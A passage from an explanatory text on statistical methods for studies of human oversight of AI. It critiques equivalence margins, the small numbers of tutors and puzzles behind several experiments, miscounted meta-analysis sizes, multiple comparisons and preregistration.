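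*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI tutors with human tutors. Its 2,383 participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The equivalence margin was 0.25 standard deviations of the learning gain, or 4.09 percentage points. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to +1.03. This interval lies within the margin, so the two counted as equivalent.

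The margin was generous, though, because AI tutoring beat the videos by only 6.15 points. A tutor could have lost up to two thirds of that benefit and still counted as equivalent. The observed interval is tighter and rules out a loss of more than about a third. Equivalence also held for the quantitative questions alone, but not for the verbal ones.

The large number of students is also a little misleading. The analysis accounted for the dependence between students who share a tutor, which left only 1.59 *degrees of freedom*, a measure of how much independent information a standard error is based on. Adding students can't fully make up for having too few tutors, just as adding overseers can't make up for having too few cases.

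Margins in standard deviations are also, perversely, more lenient when the measurement is noisier. In the running example, 0.25 standard deviations of the gain is 3.8 points with 20 cases per condition but 2.2 points with 80. Researchers should therefore set the margin in correct decisions or in harm prevented.

Showing that a tool does almost nothing takes more data than showing that it helps. If the true average effect is zero and the margin is 2 points, the study in the running example needs about 500 people, each working in both conditions, even before accounting for variation between cases. A buyer who only wants to rule out a benefit of 2 points or more, not a harm of that size, needs about 360 people.

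### Two versions of the same experiment

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, where they chose the missing panel of a pattern. The people were split into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a heatmap, a written explanation from a language model, or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

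When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, and reported p < 0.001 for the differences in recovery. But it gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for recovery and for accuracy, so one of the two values is probably a mistake. The test also included an automated policy as a sixth group, although the researchers had calculated that policy's results from the answers of the people who saw probabilities.

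The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compares recovery across the four groups who saw the AI's answer and reports p = 0.055. The percentages are the same in both versions, but the evidence that seemed overwhelming in the earlier version is borderline in the revised one.

Even 0.055 does not account for differences between the puzzles, which are the largest problem. The percentages come from 13 of 80 decisions and 30 of 80, and each set of 80 covers only four puzzles. According to the appendix of the revised version, the two conditions used different puzzles and different AIs. The group with explanations saw errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the group with probabilities saw errors by DCNet, a specialised puzzle-solving network. If the puzzles varied in difficulty as much as the reasoning questions of Jones and colleagues, the gap of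 21 points would have a standard error of about 13, and its confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 46. Perhaps the gap arose because the puzzles Claude failed on are also harder for people.

The comparison is also between two kinds of help, so it can't show whether explanations are worse than the AI's answer alone. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, at 57.0% against 53.5%.

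A second experiment used questions from law-school admission tests, with 80 people in four conditions. Written explanations from a language model gave the highest accuracy, 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone. This 24-point gain is more convincing, because it would be about three standard errors from zero even if the effect of explanations varied between the ten questions by 15 points. The recovery rates of 47.5% and 27.5% are less certain, because they again depend on four wrong answers per person, and the paper again reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the value of explanations depends on the task, which may well be true, but the first experiment contributes little evidence for it.

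### Pooling studies doesn't remove the problem

A meta-analysis combines many studies, which should help if each is too small. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), mentioned earlier, is the largest meta-analysis on this subject that later papers regularly cite. In it, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

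Later papers sometimes misreport the size of the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. *Explanations are a Means to an End* calls it a meta-analysis of 370 studies. The preprint, the published version and the replies to referees all give 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, and the preprint and the replies add that these came from 74 papers. Each experiment supplied an average of 3.5 effect sizes, and results from one experiment tend to share its people, task and interface, so they are not independent, just as 1,000 judgements from 50 people are not. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model to allow for this, but a reader who thinks there were 370 separate studies will overestimate the evidence.

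Vaccaro and colleagues' result on explanations is also weaker than it sounds. It compares experiments that provided explanations with experiments that didn't, and because explanations weren't randomly assigned, the two groups may differ in many other ways. They suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations, but this average may also hide a mix of positive and negative effects.

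*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI achieved alone when participants learned whether their decisions were right, and with worse results when they didn't. This is another comparison between studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the overall result on explanations as settled.

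The studies' results also vary far more than expected by chance. *I²*, which estimates the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain, was 97.7%. Combining people and AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone when people were better than the AI, but reduced it by 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on how many studies there were of each kind, and it is a poor prediction for any particular tool.

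Vaccaro and colleagues weighted results by their variation across participants and acknowledge that they didn't account for the number of cases, which ranged from 15 to 500 across experiments. If a tool's effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, the cases alone contribute a standard error of 3.9 points with 15 cases and 0.7 with 500. A study with many participants and few cases can thus get much more weight than it should.

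In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee also objected that average performance doesn't capture the benefit of catching rare but serious errors. More studies of average accuracy would not answer this objection.

### Many outcomes, and what to register in advance

A study of oversight may measure accuracy, error-catching, false alarms, time, confidence and trust, and each extra outcome adds another chance of a false positive. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared four versions of an interface for checking an AI's plans, measuring accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance. Four versions make six pairs, so three outcomes allow 18 comparisons. If the versions did not differ on any outcome and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be about 60%.

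After correction for multiple comparisons, most of the differences between versions in the paper were not significant. But correction also increases the sample size needed. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 18 would raise the running example from 106 people per group to nearly 200. It is usually better to name one main outcome and treat the others as exploratory.

A study's conclusion may depend on which outcome the reader looks at. Jones and colleagues registered eight hypotheses before their first experiment and tested them on two outcomes: how far people's confidence moved towards the AI's position, and whether they finally accepted it. The first outcome supported the prediction that a helpful model would be more persuasive than a mixed one (p = 0.026), but the second did not (p = 0.086). The researchers had registered both outcomes, so readers can at least see that the results disagree.

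Detecting whether a tool helps experts 5 points more than novices takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of 5 points. Each group's estimate uses only half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

A useful registration for an oversight study would specify the estimand, the main outcome, the smallest effect worth having, the rules for excluding people, and the numbers of people and cases. It should also say how the analysis will handle variation between cases, since that choice alone can decide whether a result is significant. Plans can still fail, as when Spillner and colleagues hid an attention check inside one of the AI's explanations and 87% of the participants who saw it did not pass. The researchers dropped their original questions and presented the analysis as exploratory, so readers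 can treat its findings as hypotheses to test on new people and cases.
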